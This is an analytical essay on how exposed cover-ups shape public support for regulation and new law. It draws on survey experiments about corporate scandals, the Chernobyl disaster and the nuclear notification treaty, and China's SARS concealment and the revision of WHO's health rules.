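MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, a summary of research on 280 recalls, lists voluntary recalls among the best strategies for a company's long-term value. In the short term, however, a voluntary recall can lower the share price. Investors may suspect that a company wouldn't volunteer for the expense unless the defect was serious. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price might therefore prefer to wait, even though waiting is worse for the company in the long run.

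Candour can also backfire because people count reports without asking how many are missing. If a candid and a concealing developer in the example each have 20 incidents, the candid one reports 19 and the concealing one reports 4. A newspaper that ranks them by number of reports will make the candid developer look nearly five times as dangerous. A law requiring both to report won't correct this ranking unless somebody also checks for unreported incidents.

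## How scandal coverage changes support for regulation

Anger and suspicion after an exposure change the law only if journalists pursue the story, readers conclude that the rules are too weak, and enough readers care that politicians worry about ignoring them. Political scientists have mostly studied these steps separately, counting front-page stories to find out which revelations get attention and using surveys to measure anger, opinions and willingness to act. Evidence on the last step, from public opinion to votes in a parliament, comes mainly from the histories of particular laws.

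### Which revelations become scandals

Nyhan (2014), in *Scandal Potential*, asked why American presidents suffer scandals at some times and not others. He dated each scandal from the first front-page Washington Post story that called a controversy about the president or his administration a scandal. He found 28 scandals between 1977 and 2008.

Nyhan expected scandals to depend on two things besides the evidence of wrongdoing. Opposition politicians and reporters have an eager audience for accusations when the other party's voters dislike the president, and accusations have to compete with other news for space when a lot is happening. He measured this competition by the length of the first items on the evening television news, which run longer when something important has happened. Because a scandal can itself lengthen these items, he relied on events that no president could time, such as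 hurricanes, plane crashes and celebrity deaths.

The president's approval among opposition voters and the amount of competing news both had large effects on the chance of a new scandal. In autumn 2003, when 16% of Democrats approved of George W. Bush, the Washington Post began to call the leak of a CIA officer's identity a scandal. Nyhan's model gives a 52% chance of a new scandal in that week, but only 11% if 80% of Democrats had approved of Bush, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The model also estimates that in a quiet news week in March 1992, a story as big as the death of Princess Diana would have cut the chance from 10.5% to 3.6%.

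The 52% figure is better read as part of a comparison than as a forecast. Scandals began in fewer than 2% of the 1,670 weeks Nyhan studied, and his simulation leaves out lasting differences between presidents. He also couldn't count the accusations that never became scandals, so we can't infer from his results how often newspapers ignore good evidence.

Political hostility probably matters less when a company has hidden something, because no party automatically gains when the company is disgraced. Culpepper and colleagues point out that journalists then have to guess what will shock the public without the usual signals from opposition politicians. But competing news should matter just as much. A forged safety record that leaks during a hurricane may get a few lines on an inside page, although it would have led the news a week earlier. A whistleblower who controls the timing can avoid some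 of this competition by waiting for a quieter week.

### Denying and confessing

How the accused respond may affect how long the story lasts. Hood, Jennings and Copeland point out in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective* that political folklore offers contradictory advice. According to one saying, "the cover-up is worse than the crime", but a former aide to Richard Nixon recommended admitting nothing and denying everything.

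Hood and his co-authors compared four heads of government accused of personal misconduct. Bill Clinton had lied about an affair, while Tony Blair, Ireland's Bertie Ahern and Canada's Jean Chrétien faced accusations about money. They scored newspaper articles from 0 for neutral reporting to 5 for the harshest blame and combined each day's scores into a daily score, which averaged about 2. They then looked at how the daily score changed after 106 responses by the leaders or their staff.

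Denials tended to be followed by more blame. Compared with what past coverage would have predicted, the blame score was 1.2 points higher the day after a leader's side denied that there was a problem, and 3.1 points higher two days after it admitted the problem but denied responsibility. When leaders personally accepted responsibility, the score was 6.1 points lower the next day and 3.9 points lower the day after that. Admissions had no clear effect when the analysis included those made by spokespeople. Even denials were followed by less blame two days later if the leader made them in person.

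This only partly supports the saying about cover-ups. The study didn't separate false denials from true ones, and it measured two days of press coverage, not whether anybody lost office or changed a law. Clinton's side also made 15 of the 22 admissions of responsibility, so the result may mostly describe him. Leaders may also confess when reporters have little left to reveal, in which case the coverage would have faded anyway.

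If the pattern holds for companies, an executive who accepts responsibility on the first day may end the coverage before legislators take an interest, whereas continued denial gives journalists a reason to keep reporting.

### What readers want after reading about a scandal

Culpepper and his colleagues used the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 to test the effect of coverage. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used a Facebook app to obtain private information on up to 87 million people, which it could use to target voters with political messages. In March 2023 the researchers surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about regulating technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people back and randomly assigned them to read either an article about the scandal or a neutral one about a retailer. Both surveys were completed by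 3,986 people, about 1,000 in each country.

Participants rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was that governments should regulate technology companies more even if this meant fewer inventions like the iPhone. Those who had read about the scandal supported regulation more in all four countries. The effect was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The effects in France and Germany were not statistically distinguishable from either.

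The scandal article also made people care more about technology regulation. When asked how important the issue was to them personally, its readers answered 0.44 points higher on average than the other group. Political scientists call the importance people attach to an issue its salience. It matters because a voter who only mildly favours a rule gives politicians little reason to offend an industry.

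The effect didn't depend on political leanings. Among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, the share strongly in favour of regulation rose from 36% to 50%, and among progressives it rose from 53% to 63%. These figures compare the same readers before and after the article, without subtracting any change in the comparison group, so they may overstate the article's effect.

Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than support for regulation. In the researchers' analysis, anger accounts for over 99% of the article's effects on support, salience and willingness to act. That share is probably too high, because the researchers randomly assigned only the articles, and people who learned most from the article may also have been the angriest. Their coefficients also imply a smaller share for salience. Each extra point of anger went with 0.194 more points of salience, so the 1.58-point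 rise in anger explains about 0.31 of the 0.44-point increase in salience, or 70%.

People who were angry at technology companies before the experiment changed their views less than people who weren't (0.13 points versus 0.32). A scandal therefore also affects people who weren't already critical of the company. The smaller change among angry people agrees with the research on trust, in which people with firm opinions were hard to move in either direction.

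The researchers also asked how likely participants were to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information in the coming year. The article raised these intentions in Germany and the United States, but the increases in France and the United Kingdom were too small to rule out chance. Readers who came to see the issue as more important also became more willing to act. They had been less active and less trusting of the government than other readers, so scandals may draw in people who normally ignore politics. But this is a correlation among people who all read the same article, and saying you might protest is much easier than protesting.

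The experiment's main weakness as evidence about cover-ups is that no group read that Facebook had promptly reported the misuse. One group read about a scandal and the other about a shop, so readers may have objected to what happened to the data rather than to any secrecy about it. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which could have angered people by itself. Like the experiments on betrayal, this one therefore can't isolate the effect of concealment.

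### Evidence from bank scandals

Culpepper, Jung and Lee, in *Banklash*, had earlier found a similar effect for banks. In 2020 they surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. After first asking about existing opinions, they showed people articles that used the language of real reports on bank scandals, and later repeated the experiment with different scandals. Across the six countries combined, every kind of scandal article increased support for financial regulation. Results for single countries varied more, and the second experiment matched the first in four of the six countries. Anger accounted for part of the effect here too, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects.

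Culpepper (2021) reported that articles changed opinions most consistently when they connected the scandal to political capture, meaning the industry's hold over the politicians who should control it. A cover-up involving inspectors or ministers might therefore create more demand for new rules than one a company managed alone. This is an extrapolation, because politicians can be captured without hiding anything.

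Banking may be an unusually favourable subject for such experiments. In every country, at least 40% of participants said they understood the important issues in finance slightly well or not well at all. Political scientists call issues that people find difficult to understand "hard" issues, and people who don't have a settled view or a party line to follow are easier to persuade. Culpepper and Lee's *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal* found no significant relationship in a 2018 survey between Australians' party identification and their views on financial regulation. Rules for nuclear inspections or AI developers may be hard issues too, at least until parties adopt opposing positions on them.

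### FTX and the effect of party loyalty

Researchers were able to study the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, as it happened. They had already surveyed a large group of people about politics and were watching Twitter and Google searches for a big enough corporate scandal. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had secretly diverted customers' money. He was the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in that year's elections.

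Within weeks, 2,036 Americans from the original group answered a new survey. About two-thirds could pick out FTX from a list as a recent news story, and the researchers counted these people as exposed to the scandal. Their support for regulating cryptocurrency averaged 3.76 out of 5, against 3.68 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But Democrats who knew of the scandal were 0.19 points more supportive than Democrats who didn't, while Republicans who knew of it were 0.21 points less supportive than Republicans who didn't. This partisan split was still there in March 2023, when 1,679 of the respondents answered again.

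At about the same time, the researchers ran an experiment with 968 other Americans, and the pattern reversed. Reading an article about FTX raised support for regulation by 0.11 points on average. The increase came almost entirely from Republicans, especially strong Republicans. Republican support rose by 0.23 points, and Democratic support didn't change.

The researchers think the results differ because people in the first study had chosen their own news. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about Bankman-Fried's morals, and left-leaning ones wrote more about weak regulation. When asked what had caused the scandal, 41% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats chose executives' moral failings, which new rules wouldn't obviously fix. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of a book by Culpepper and Lee, reports that 42% of Democrats who had first heard of the scandal from a left-leaning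 source blamed weak regulation, compared with only 12% of Republicans who had heard of it from a right-leaning one.

In the experiment, by contrast, everyone read the same article, which named no newspaper as its source and discussed the weak rules as well as the fraud. Republicans may have read an argument that their usual news sources had left out. Democrats may have already heard it, and their support averaged 4.18 out of 5 before they read the article, leaving little room for an increase.

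This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, having expected the article to shift opinion in both parties. And when they looked only at people who had never heard of FTX, Democrats still didn't respond, so earlier news coverage can't be the whole reason. In the first study, people who followed the scandal were richer and better informed than people who missed it, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain.

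FTX shows how an exposed deception can fail to produce a demand for rules. In polls taken after the collapse, about 70% of Democrats and about 70% of Republicans wanted a court to convict its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and a court did so in 2023 under existing law. But the parties disagreed about whether the fraud reflected one man's dishonesty or a lack of oversight. The same question arises whenever a company has forged its records, and its managers have a strong incentive to blame a few employees.

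### From public opinion to new laws

A change of 0.1 or 0.3 points on a survey scale is weak evidence that a legislature would vote differently. Participants also answered soon after reading the articles, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the effect would last the months or years a bill takes to pass.

Prospect recounts two of Culpepper and Lee's case histories. One concerns the Dodd–Frank bill, a package of financial rules drafted after the 2008 crisis, which Republicans in the United States Senate were blocking in April 2010. Senator Carl Levin then questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about internal emails showing that the bank had knowingly misled its clients. The Republicans soon stopped resisting, and the bill became law within three months. According to Culpepper and Lee, nobody in Congress had changed their mind about its content, but opposing it had become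 too politically damaging.

By June 2013, a draft data protection law, the GDPR, had been stuck in the European Parliament for almost 18 months, with more than 3,000 proposed amendments. Four days after the member of parliament in charge of it complained about this to Le Monde, newspapers published the first of Edward Snowden's leaks, on American surveillance and technology companies' role in it. The following March, Parliament passed the law with ten votes against.

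In both cases, the documents revealed something that powerful organisations had kept from the people affected, and a blocked bill began to advance soon afterwards. Both bills had been drafted before the exposure, so the scandals helped supporters overcome opposition to an existing proposal, which is easier than writing a new one while the public is still angry. The timing alone does not prove that the bills would have failed without the scandals.

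Exxon is the counterexample. In 2015 Inside Climate News revealed that the company's scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s and briefed its management, but Exxon then publicly cast doubt on climate science for decades. Prospect describes no visible effect on American climate policy. Culpepper and Lee think this is because most Americans had already made up their minds about the climate. In their 2023 survey of 36,000 people in four countries, Americans stood out for how certain they were that they understood the issue.

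Prospect's reviewer adds that the book's most convincing examples of success are all at least ten years old. Since then, audiences have split further between rival news sources, and people who hear different accounts of the same deception are less likely to demand the same remedy.

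## How Chernobyl discredited secrecy and produced a duty to notify

The Chernobyl disaster also strengthened plans that already existed. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced a policy of openness before the explosion, and nuclear officials had written voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents. Within five months, Soviet newspapers were covering accidents more freely and states had adopted a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. Both changes followed a failed cover-up and the worst reactor accident in history, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

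### What officials hid, and from whom

The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a bungled test of a safety system. *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), a secret CIA assessment that the agency released in 2025, is one of the fullest contemporary accounts of the political aftermath. It says that Gorbachev and other leaders heard the news early that morning, and that members of a government commission reached the plant within hours. By evening, army chemical troops were measuring the radiation.

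In Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived, schools and shops stayed open. The hospital was already receiving casualties, but health officers there told residents who asked that there had been no accident. About 36 hours after the explosion, more than 1,100 buses began evacuating the town, and residents had less than an hour's warning.

By then the wind had carried radioactive dust some 900 miles to Sweden. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a collection of translated documents with commentary, reports that experts in Stockholm worked out almost all of what had happened. Sweden demanded an explanation, and at 9 p.m. on 28 April the Soviet news agency issued a short statement. It admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor and that people were injured, but it did not indicate the scale of the accident or give any advice (RFE/RL, *Chornobyl 20 Years After*, 2006).

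The 2.5 million people of Kiev, about 100 kilometres to the south, waited longer for a warning. The KGB confiscated radiation meters from institutes there, and the May Day celebrations went ahead. Buses that had evacuated Pripyat went back to Kiev in time for the holiday, and returned only afterwards to evacuate the town of Chernobyl, 15 kilometres from the reactor. The Ukrainian health minister gave the first public warning on 5 May. Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident in a televised speech on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion.

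Officials kept quiet about the reactor's design for even longer. Boris Shcherbina, who led the investigation, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 3 July that the staff had broken the rules but that reactors of this type were also "potentially dangerous". Plants that used them had made 381 emergency shutdowns in five years. In August, Soviet delegates in Vienna presented a report that mainly blamed the operators. The Soviet public received only a 20-page summary of it, in two technical journals.

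Some of the early delay may have been honest confusion, which is a reasonable excuse for the first hours but not for the silence of the next two days. In September Shcherbina claimed that officials hadn't understood how large the accident was or that contamination would cross the border. Plant staff had reported lower radiation levels to their superiors than they had measured, so officials in Moscow may also have been misled at first. But the army had its own readings by the first evening, and the CIA concluded that the leaders had the channels they needed to judge the situation.

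It is less clear who in Moscow wanted the silence. In one account, Gorbachev argued for prompt publication and most of the Politburo overruled him. In another, the Ukrainian party leader, Vladimir Shcherbitsky, asked him for instructions within an hour of the accident, and Gorbachev told him to say nothing. CIA analysts suspected that Gorbachev's supporters might have spread the more flattering account.

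### An argument against the old guard

Soviet officials defended the silence as a way to prevent panic. One of the reactor's designers told an Italian newspaper that "we could not cause terror in Kiev". But the silence frightened people. Residents noticed that party members' families had suddenly left for a "vacation" on 28 April. A rumour spread that 15,000 people were dying of radiation sickness in Kiev's hospitals. People in Kiev also heard that Poland had given children iodine to protect them, while their own government had given them no instructions.

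The failed cover-up allowed supporters of *glasnost*, Gorbachev's policy of openness, to argue that secrecy had harmed the government it was meant to protect. Articles in Pravda, the party newspaper, argued that the lack of full information had encouraged harmful rumours. Fedor Burlatsky, a well-known journalist, said the early silence had damaged the government's credibility. These arguments could persuade even an official who saw nothing wrong with lying to the public, because the lie had plainly failed. But they depended on the fallout reaching Sweden. When the Mayak explosion contaminated only Soviet territory in 1957, officials could regard the same kind of silence as a success.

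Many Soviet citizens still distrusted their government after the secret was out. They didn't believe its claim that the fallout would not significantly raise the normal incidence of cancer, although most official Western estimates agreed. In April 1987, more than 25,000 people in Kiev asked for complete medical check-ups within a few days. Openness might not have reassured everyone either. Swedish authorities were completely open about the fallout, according to a report by their radiation protection institute, yet the public was sometimes dissatisfied because the information kept changing and the units of measurement were confusing.

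Gorbachev directed the discontent at selected people. Several senior officials in the nuclear industry lost their jobs, the party expelled 27 officials, and a court sentenced six plant managers to between two and ten years in labour camps. Most of the accusations concerned safety violations or neglect of the evacuees, not the failure to tell the public. Shcherbitsky kept his post, although Kiev had celebrated May Day in the fallout under his leadership.

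In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, the historian Vladislav Zubok writes that Gorbachev scapegoated the elderly heads of the atomic industry. Gorbachev accused the industry's establishment of servility, cliquishness and persecuting people who thought differently, and treated it as proof that the whole Soviet system was sick. Zubok considers this unfair to one of the few Soviet industries with world-class achievements. At the July meeting, Gorbachev also attacked the industry for building plants close to cities, although the party leadership had approved the sites.

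Gorbachev benefited from the case against secrecy even though he had said nothing publicly about the accident for 18 days. He could do this because he still controlled who lost their jobs and, largely, what the newspapers printed. In a country with an organised opposition, his silence would have been an obvious target.

The effect on domestic rules was weaker. The government created a ministry to run all nuclear power plants and, in 1987, issued a new decree on nuclear safety, but the decree focused on new plants and did little about the dangerous ones already running. The government still planned to double nuclear electricity output between 1985 and 1990. Protesters had some success against individual projects. Valery Legasov, a leading nuclear scientist, said public pressure had led to the cancellation of plants at Minsk and Odessa. But these protests might well have happened without a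 cover-up, because the explosion itself gave people good reason to oppose a reactor near their home.

### Whether Chernobyl caused glasnost

Gorbachev (2006), in *Turning Point at Chernobyl*, called the disaster "perhaps the main cause" of the Soviet Union's collapse, even more than his own reforms. He also wrote that Chernobyl, more than anything else, had made much greater freedom of expression possible.

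Gorbachev's account is weak evidence. He was writing 20 years later, and blaming a reactor for the Soviet collapse makes his own policies look less responsible. He also attributed the collapse to the catastrophe itself, not to the lies about it. Chernobyl harmed the state in other ways too. In early 1989 the Soviet prime minister put the cost of the clean-up at about 8 billion roubles, most of which an honest government would also have had to pay.

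Glasnost also predated the accident. Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985, and at a party congress shortly before the explosion he called frankness vital to the country's health. *Glasnost v. Glasnost’* (2013), a study of Soviet media coverage, sorts earlier writers into three camps: those who thought Chernobyl exposed glasnost as an empty slogan, those who thought it forced the leadership to become more open, and those who thought it gave Gorbachev an opportunity to push through changes he already wanted.

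The last two explanations imply different effects of an exposed cover-up. Chernobyl may have forced Gorbachev to act, in which case the exposure changed the mind of the person in charge, or it may have given him an opportunity by weakening the people who were resisting him. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what he wanted during the 18 days before his speech, and the two accounts disagree about that.

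The CIA assessment predates the Soviet Union's collapse, so knowledge of the collapse did not shape its account of glasnost. It describes the campaign as in its infancy at the time of the accident and reports that Gorbachev used the bad publicity to extend it. It also cites changes in press coverage. Soviet media promptly reported the sinking of the passenger ship *Admiral Nakhimov* in August 1986, a train collision that killed 40 people, and a methane explosion in a Ukrainian mine.

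Chernobyl itself was partly an exception to this openness. In April 1987 two Soviet journalists complained that information about the accident was becoming harder to get. Officials invited foreign reporters to the plant managers' trial that July but shut them out on the second day, possibly to keep testimony about the reactor's design secret.

The meaning of glasnost is also somewhat uncertain. *Glasnost v. Glasnost’* traces the word to Lenin, who wanted the press to criticise failings within limits the party set. By that standard, newspapers that blamed careless operators and praised heroic firemen were doing what Gorbachev had asked of them. Western observers who expected a free press were judging the coverage by a goal he may not have had in 1986.

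The failed cover-up probably sped up glasnost, a policy that already had a powerful sponsor, much as Snowden's leaks helped a data protection law that was already before the European Parliament. It is unusually hard to compare the cover-up's effects with those of prompt disclosure, because a Politburo willing to announce the explosion on the first evening would already have been practising glasnost and wouldn't have needed Chernobyl to learn the value of openness.

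### The second exposure, in 1989

In 1986 Soviet citizens learned that a reactor had exploded, but many did not know where the fallout had landed. According to the CIA, scientists warned in a confidential report intended for Gorbachev that some evacuees were living in contaminated places outside the official 30-kilometre zone. In the Mogilev region of Belarus, about 320 kilometres from the plant, officials closed wells and banned local milk and meat after radioactive rain. They evacuated only the children and told the remaining villagers very little about the danger.

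Early in 1989 Soviet newspapers printed maps showing heavy contamination far beyond the zone. Later that year the weekly Moscow News published a discussion among journalists, party officials and legislators under the headline "The Big Lie". As Lemonick reported in *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*, critics claimed that officials had delayed evacuations despite knowing of the danger, that the nuclear establishment had known the reactor was unsafe, and that the cover-up was still going on. One legislator said officials had hushed up a near accident at a similar reactor in 1976.

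Some of the charges were weaker than others. Some critics claimed the reactor had released a billion curies of radiation or more, against an official figure of 50 to 80 million. A senior safety official rejected the higher number, and American experts supported the official one. But after three years of misleading statements, even a correct official figure no longer settled an argument.

Critics in 1989 also had more ways to act on what they knew. Members of the new Soviet legislature could demand an investigation and the closure of the plant. Clean-up workers in Ukraine tried to set up a nationwide organisation to check how local officials spent the relief money. Independence movements in Ukraine and Belarus could present Chernobyl as proof that Moscow had endangered their people and then lied to them. The CIA had warned in 1987 that the accident might become "a focal point around which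 disgruntled citizens can organize".

Lemonick noticed that nearly all the accused were thought to oppose Gorbachev's reforms, while most of the accusers were reformers. The scandal could therefore help Gorbachev remove his enemies, as the first scandal had. But voters in Minsk or Kiev had no particular reason to blame only his enemies, and many of them turned against rule from Moscow altogether.

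Glasnost made this second exposure possible, so the exposure can't have caused glasnost. In 1986 the government had admitted the explosion but hidden the extent of the fallout. That partial confession left a second cover-up for journalists to expose later, when the government had much less control over them.

### Five months to a treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, had nuclear accidents on its agenda for decades before Chernobyl. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes a failed attempt in the 1960s to agree on emergency assistance. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States called for a binding convention, but states expected long negotiations and settled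 for voluntary guidelines, which appeared in 1984 and 1985.

On 21 May 1986, after Chernobyl, the IAEA's board ordered work on two conventions. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries finished the drafts by mid-August. A special conference adopted both on 26 September, about four months after the board's order, and fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed immediately.

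The drafters had existing guidelines to start from, which the Soviet Union had helped to write. At a news conference covered by the Los Angeles Times in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, was asked what difference a treaty would have made in April. He replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

Governments that wanted more nuclear power also had a reason to hurry. In the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Indonesian delegate said the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. The Philippine delegate expected the conference either to help restore public confidence or to increase scepticism. He also complained that governments had not had time to study the drafts carefully, and called the pace unprecedented in treaty-making.

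The drafters also saved time by requiring only three states to consent before the notification treaty took effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the day it was adopted, and it came into force on 27 October.

### What states must report

The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then promptly give them any information it has that could help them protect people, such as the likely cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather forecast and radiation measurements. Every member state must also name a contact point that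 is available at all times.

These duties closely match what the Soviet Union had failed to do for Sweden, but the treaty doesn't require a government to warn its own citizens, as the Soviet Union had failed to do in Pripyat. A repeat of the Mayak explosion, with fallout confined to one country, would not trigger the duty to notify. Nor would forged inspection records like TEPCO's, if no release was likely.

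The state that has the accident makes the first judgement about whether fallout may cross a border. A government could therefore claim, as Shcherbina did to excuse the Soviet delay, that it hadn't realised the danger to its neighbours. The treaty provides no inspectors to check this claim and sets no penalty for late notification. States can send disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of both when it joins. A government may also insist that other states keep the information it gives them confidential.

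Some delegates had wanted the treaty to require more. The Netherlands urged states to report every accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, even if no fallout was likely to leave the country. The conference passed such proposals on to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The treaty also excluded accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

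A companion treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, took effect in February 1987. States must tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could provide, but each can refuse a request for help. Foreign helpers receive immunity from arrest and lawsuits, and the country that requests aid must pay for whatever others don't donate.

### Late notice or fallout

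Western governments were indignant about the Soviet delay, and the notification treaty directly addresses that complaint. But they had grounds to complain only because the fallout had reached them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA attribute the change in attitudes mainly to these cross-border effects, which made it hard to keep treating reactor safety as a purely national matter.

Comparing Chernobyl with earlier accidents helps a little in judging the effect of secrecy. The Soviet government hid the Mayak explosion for decades, but the fallout stayed within the Soviet Union, and the exposure of the accident in the 1970s produced no treaty. Three Mile Island became public almost at once, did little harm abroad, and led only to guidelines. Chernobyl combined secrecy with fallout across Europe. The comparison lacks an accident of the same size that a government reported to its neighbours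 on the first day, so it can't show how much the secrecy added to the political response.

States adopted the assistance treaty on the same day as the notification treaty, after the same few weeks of drafting, although it deals with the shortage of help after an accident and not with late notice. This suggests that alarm about the accident was enough to get a modest agreement through, even without the secrecy. The failure to warn Sweden probably explains why one of the two treaties concerned notification and why hardly anyone could object to it in public.

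More expensive reforms came later, if at all. West European governments said the fallout had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food, but the Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation. States agreed in 1988 to link the two existing treaties on liability for nuclear damage and adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994. Promising to report future accidents cost far less than paying for the damage from Chernobyl or rebuilding unsafe reactors. The outrage over late notice may have made it easier for governments to start with the cheapest remedy.

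## How China's exposed SARS cover-up changed the World Health Organization's powers

After Chernobyl, states agreed to notify their neighbours of nuclear accidents that could affect them, but no treaty required a government to report a new disease. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002, Chinese officials hid it for months. A retired surgeon exposed the extent of Beijing's outbreak in April 2003. Two years later, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted rules that let the agency act on information from sources other than governments. But WHO had been revising its rules since the 1990s, so the exposure can't have been the only cause.

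### From Guangdong to Beijing

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. As Huang (2004) recounts in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China*, health experts sent the province a report on the unknown disease on 27 January. They had marked it "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year.

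Under Chinese law, an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry or a body it had authorised announced it. Doctors and journalists who mentioned the new disease therefore risked punishment. Because the report was marked secret, Guangdong's health officials also could not discuss it with other provinces or neighbouring Hong Kong.

By 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were texting one another about a "deadly flu". Three days later provincial officials announced 305 cases at press conferences, but the city government claimed the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under control. After some journalists criticised the official response, Guangdong's propaganda officials stopped the coverage on 23 February. The National People's Congress, China's parliament, was about to meet, and officials wanted nothing to disturb it.

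The first SARS patient in northern China entered a Beijing military hospital on 2 March, and doctors there knew little about the disease. Staff at the capital's military hospitals heard about its dangers that month but had orders not to publicise them. These hospitals also withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April, and the city government hid the situation from the Communist Party's leaders.

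It is therefore unclear how much the leaders knew. On 2 April Premier Wen Jiabao's cabinet declared SARS under effective control after a briefing from the health ministry, which didn't have the military hospitals' numbers. Fidler (2004), in *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'*, describes a systematic deception orchestrated by the party. Huang focuses more on lower officials, who distorted what they told their superiors to protect their careers. Some of the failure also came from honest ignorance, since the secret January report didn't mention that the disease seemed very contagious.

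### Jiang Yanyong's count

On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that Beijing had seen only 12 cases, all infected elsewhere. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at a military hospital, knew from colleagues that this was false. The next day he sent a signed statement to Chinese state television and a Hong Kong station, but neither responded. Susan Jakes, then a Time magazine correspondent in Beijing, got the statement through a friend on 8 April and met Jiang that afternoon, as she recalls in *My Meeting With Jiang Yanyong*. Time published the story on its website the following day.

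Jiang said there were 106 cases in Beijing and that at least seven people had died. The ministry was reporting 19 cases and four deaths, according to PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003). WHO investigators were still waiting for permission to visit Beijing's hospitals. When they got in, officials tried to hide patients from them, according to Fidler. On 16 April WHO took the very unusual step of publicly criticising the Chinese government.

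The next day the party's top leaders warned officials not to cover up cases and demanded accurate reports. On 20 April they removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. By one estimate, the government had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials by the end of May.

Beijing's final count was 2,521 probable cases and 191 deaths, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, an analysis for the US Congress (Margesson and Salaam, 2003). Many of these people fell ill after Jiang's statement, so officials were hiding far fewer cases on 9 April than the gap between 19 and 2,521 suggests.

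Jakes credits Jiang with causing the two dismissals. She has an interest in her own story seeming important, but Huang also says it set off "a political earthquake". Other pressures were also growing. Foreign newspapers had been reporting a cover-up since February, and on 2 April WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its history. About 41% of China's urban residents had already heard of the disease through unofficial channels.

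Officials couldn't easily dismiss Jiang's statement as a rumour. His rank was equivalent to an American major general's, and the statement included his name and two home telephone numbers. It also gave a figure that the WHO team could try to check.

### No duty to report SARS

Tommy Thompson, the American health secretary, said that China's behaviour had cost lives in other countries. Fidler argues that it nevertheless broke no international law. The International Health Regulations, WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, dated from 1951 and originally covered six diseases. By 2003 they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's constitution imposed no specific duty to control infectious diseases or to cooperate over them.

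International law also includes unwritten custom, which forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Fidler found no custom requiring states to report outbreaks. Governments often hid outbreaks of even the diseases on the list, usually because they feared other countries would restrict trade and travel.

Fidler also considered a comparison with pollution, since some legal scholars think states must control environmental harm that crosses their borders. Other scholars dispute that rule, and he found it hard to say what would count as breaking a similar rule for disease. China had, after all, tried to contain the outbreak in Guangdong, although in secret.

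The old rules had two faults. They covered too few diseases, and the duty to report fell on governments, which often had reasons to stay quiet. SARS would have revealed the first fault even if China had reported every case immediately, but the cover-up drew attention to the second.

WHO had other sources of information. On 10 February its Beijing office received an email about the Guangdong outbreak from the son of a former employee. The same day ProMED-mail, an email service for news of outbreaks, circulated a question about deaths and hospital closures there. These may not have been the first warnings, since Huang writes that the health ministry had already informed WHO around 7 February. After the messages, WHO approached the Chinese government, but it could only ask for cooperation, and its experts didn't get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April.

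### What the 2005 Regulations require

WHO's members adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and these took effect in June 2007. The Regulations set out countries' rights and obligations in handling health events that could cross borders, according to WHO's *International health regulations*. Five articles in the Regulations deal with the problems that arose over SARS.

Article 6 replaces the short list of diseases with a general duty to notify WHO of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that could spread disease to other countries and may need a coordinated response. Governments must assess such events by asking whether:

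- the impact on public health is serious;
- the event is unusual or unexpected;
- there is a significant risk of spread abroad;
- there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government has 24 hours after its assessment to notify WHO. It must then keep supplying accurate details, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths. For a few diseases, including SARS, governments must report even a single case.

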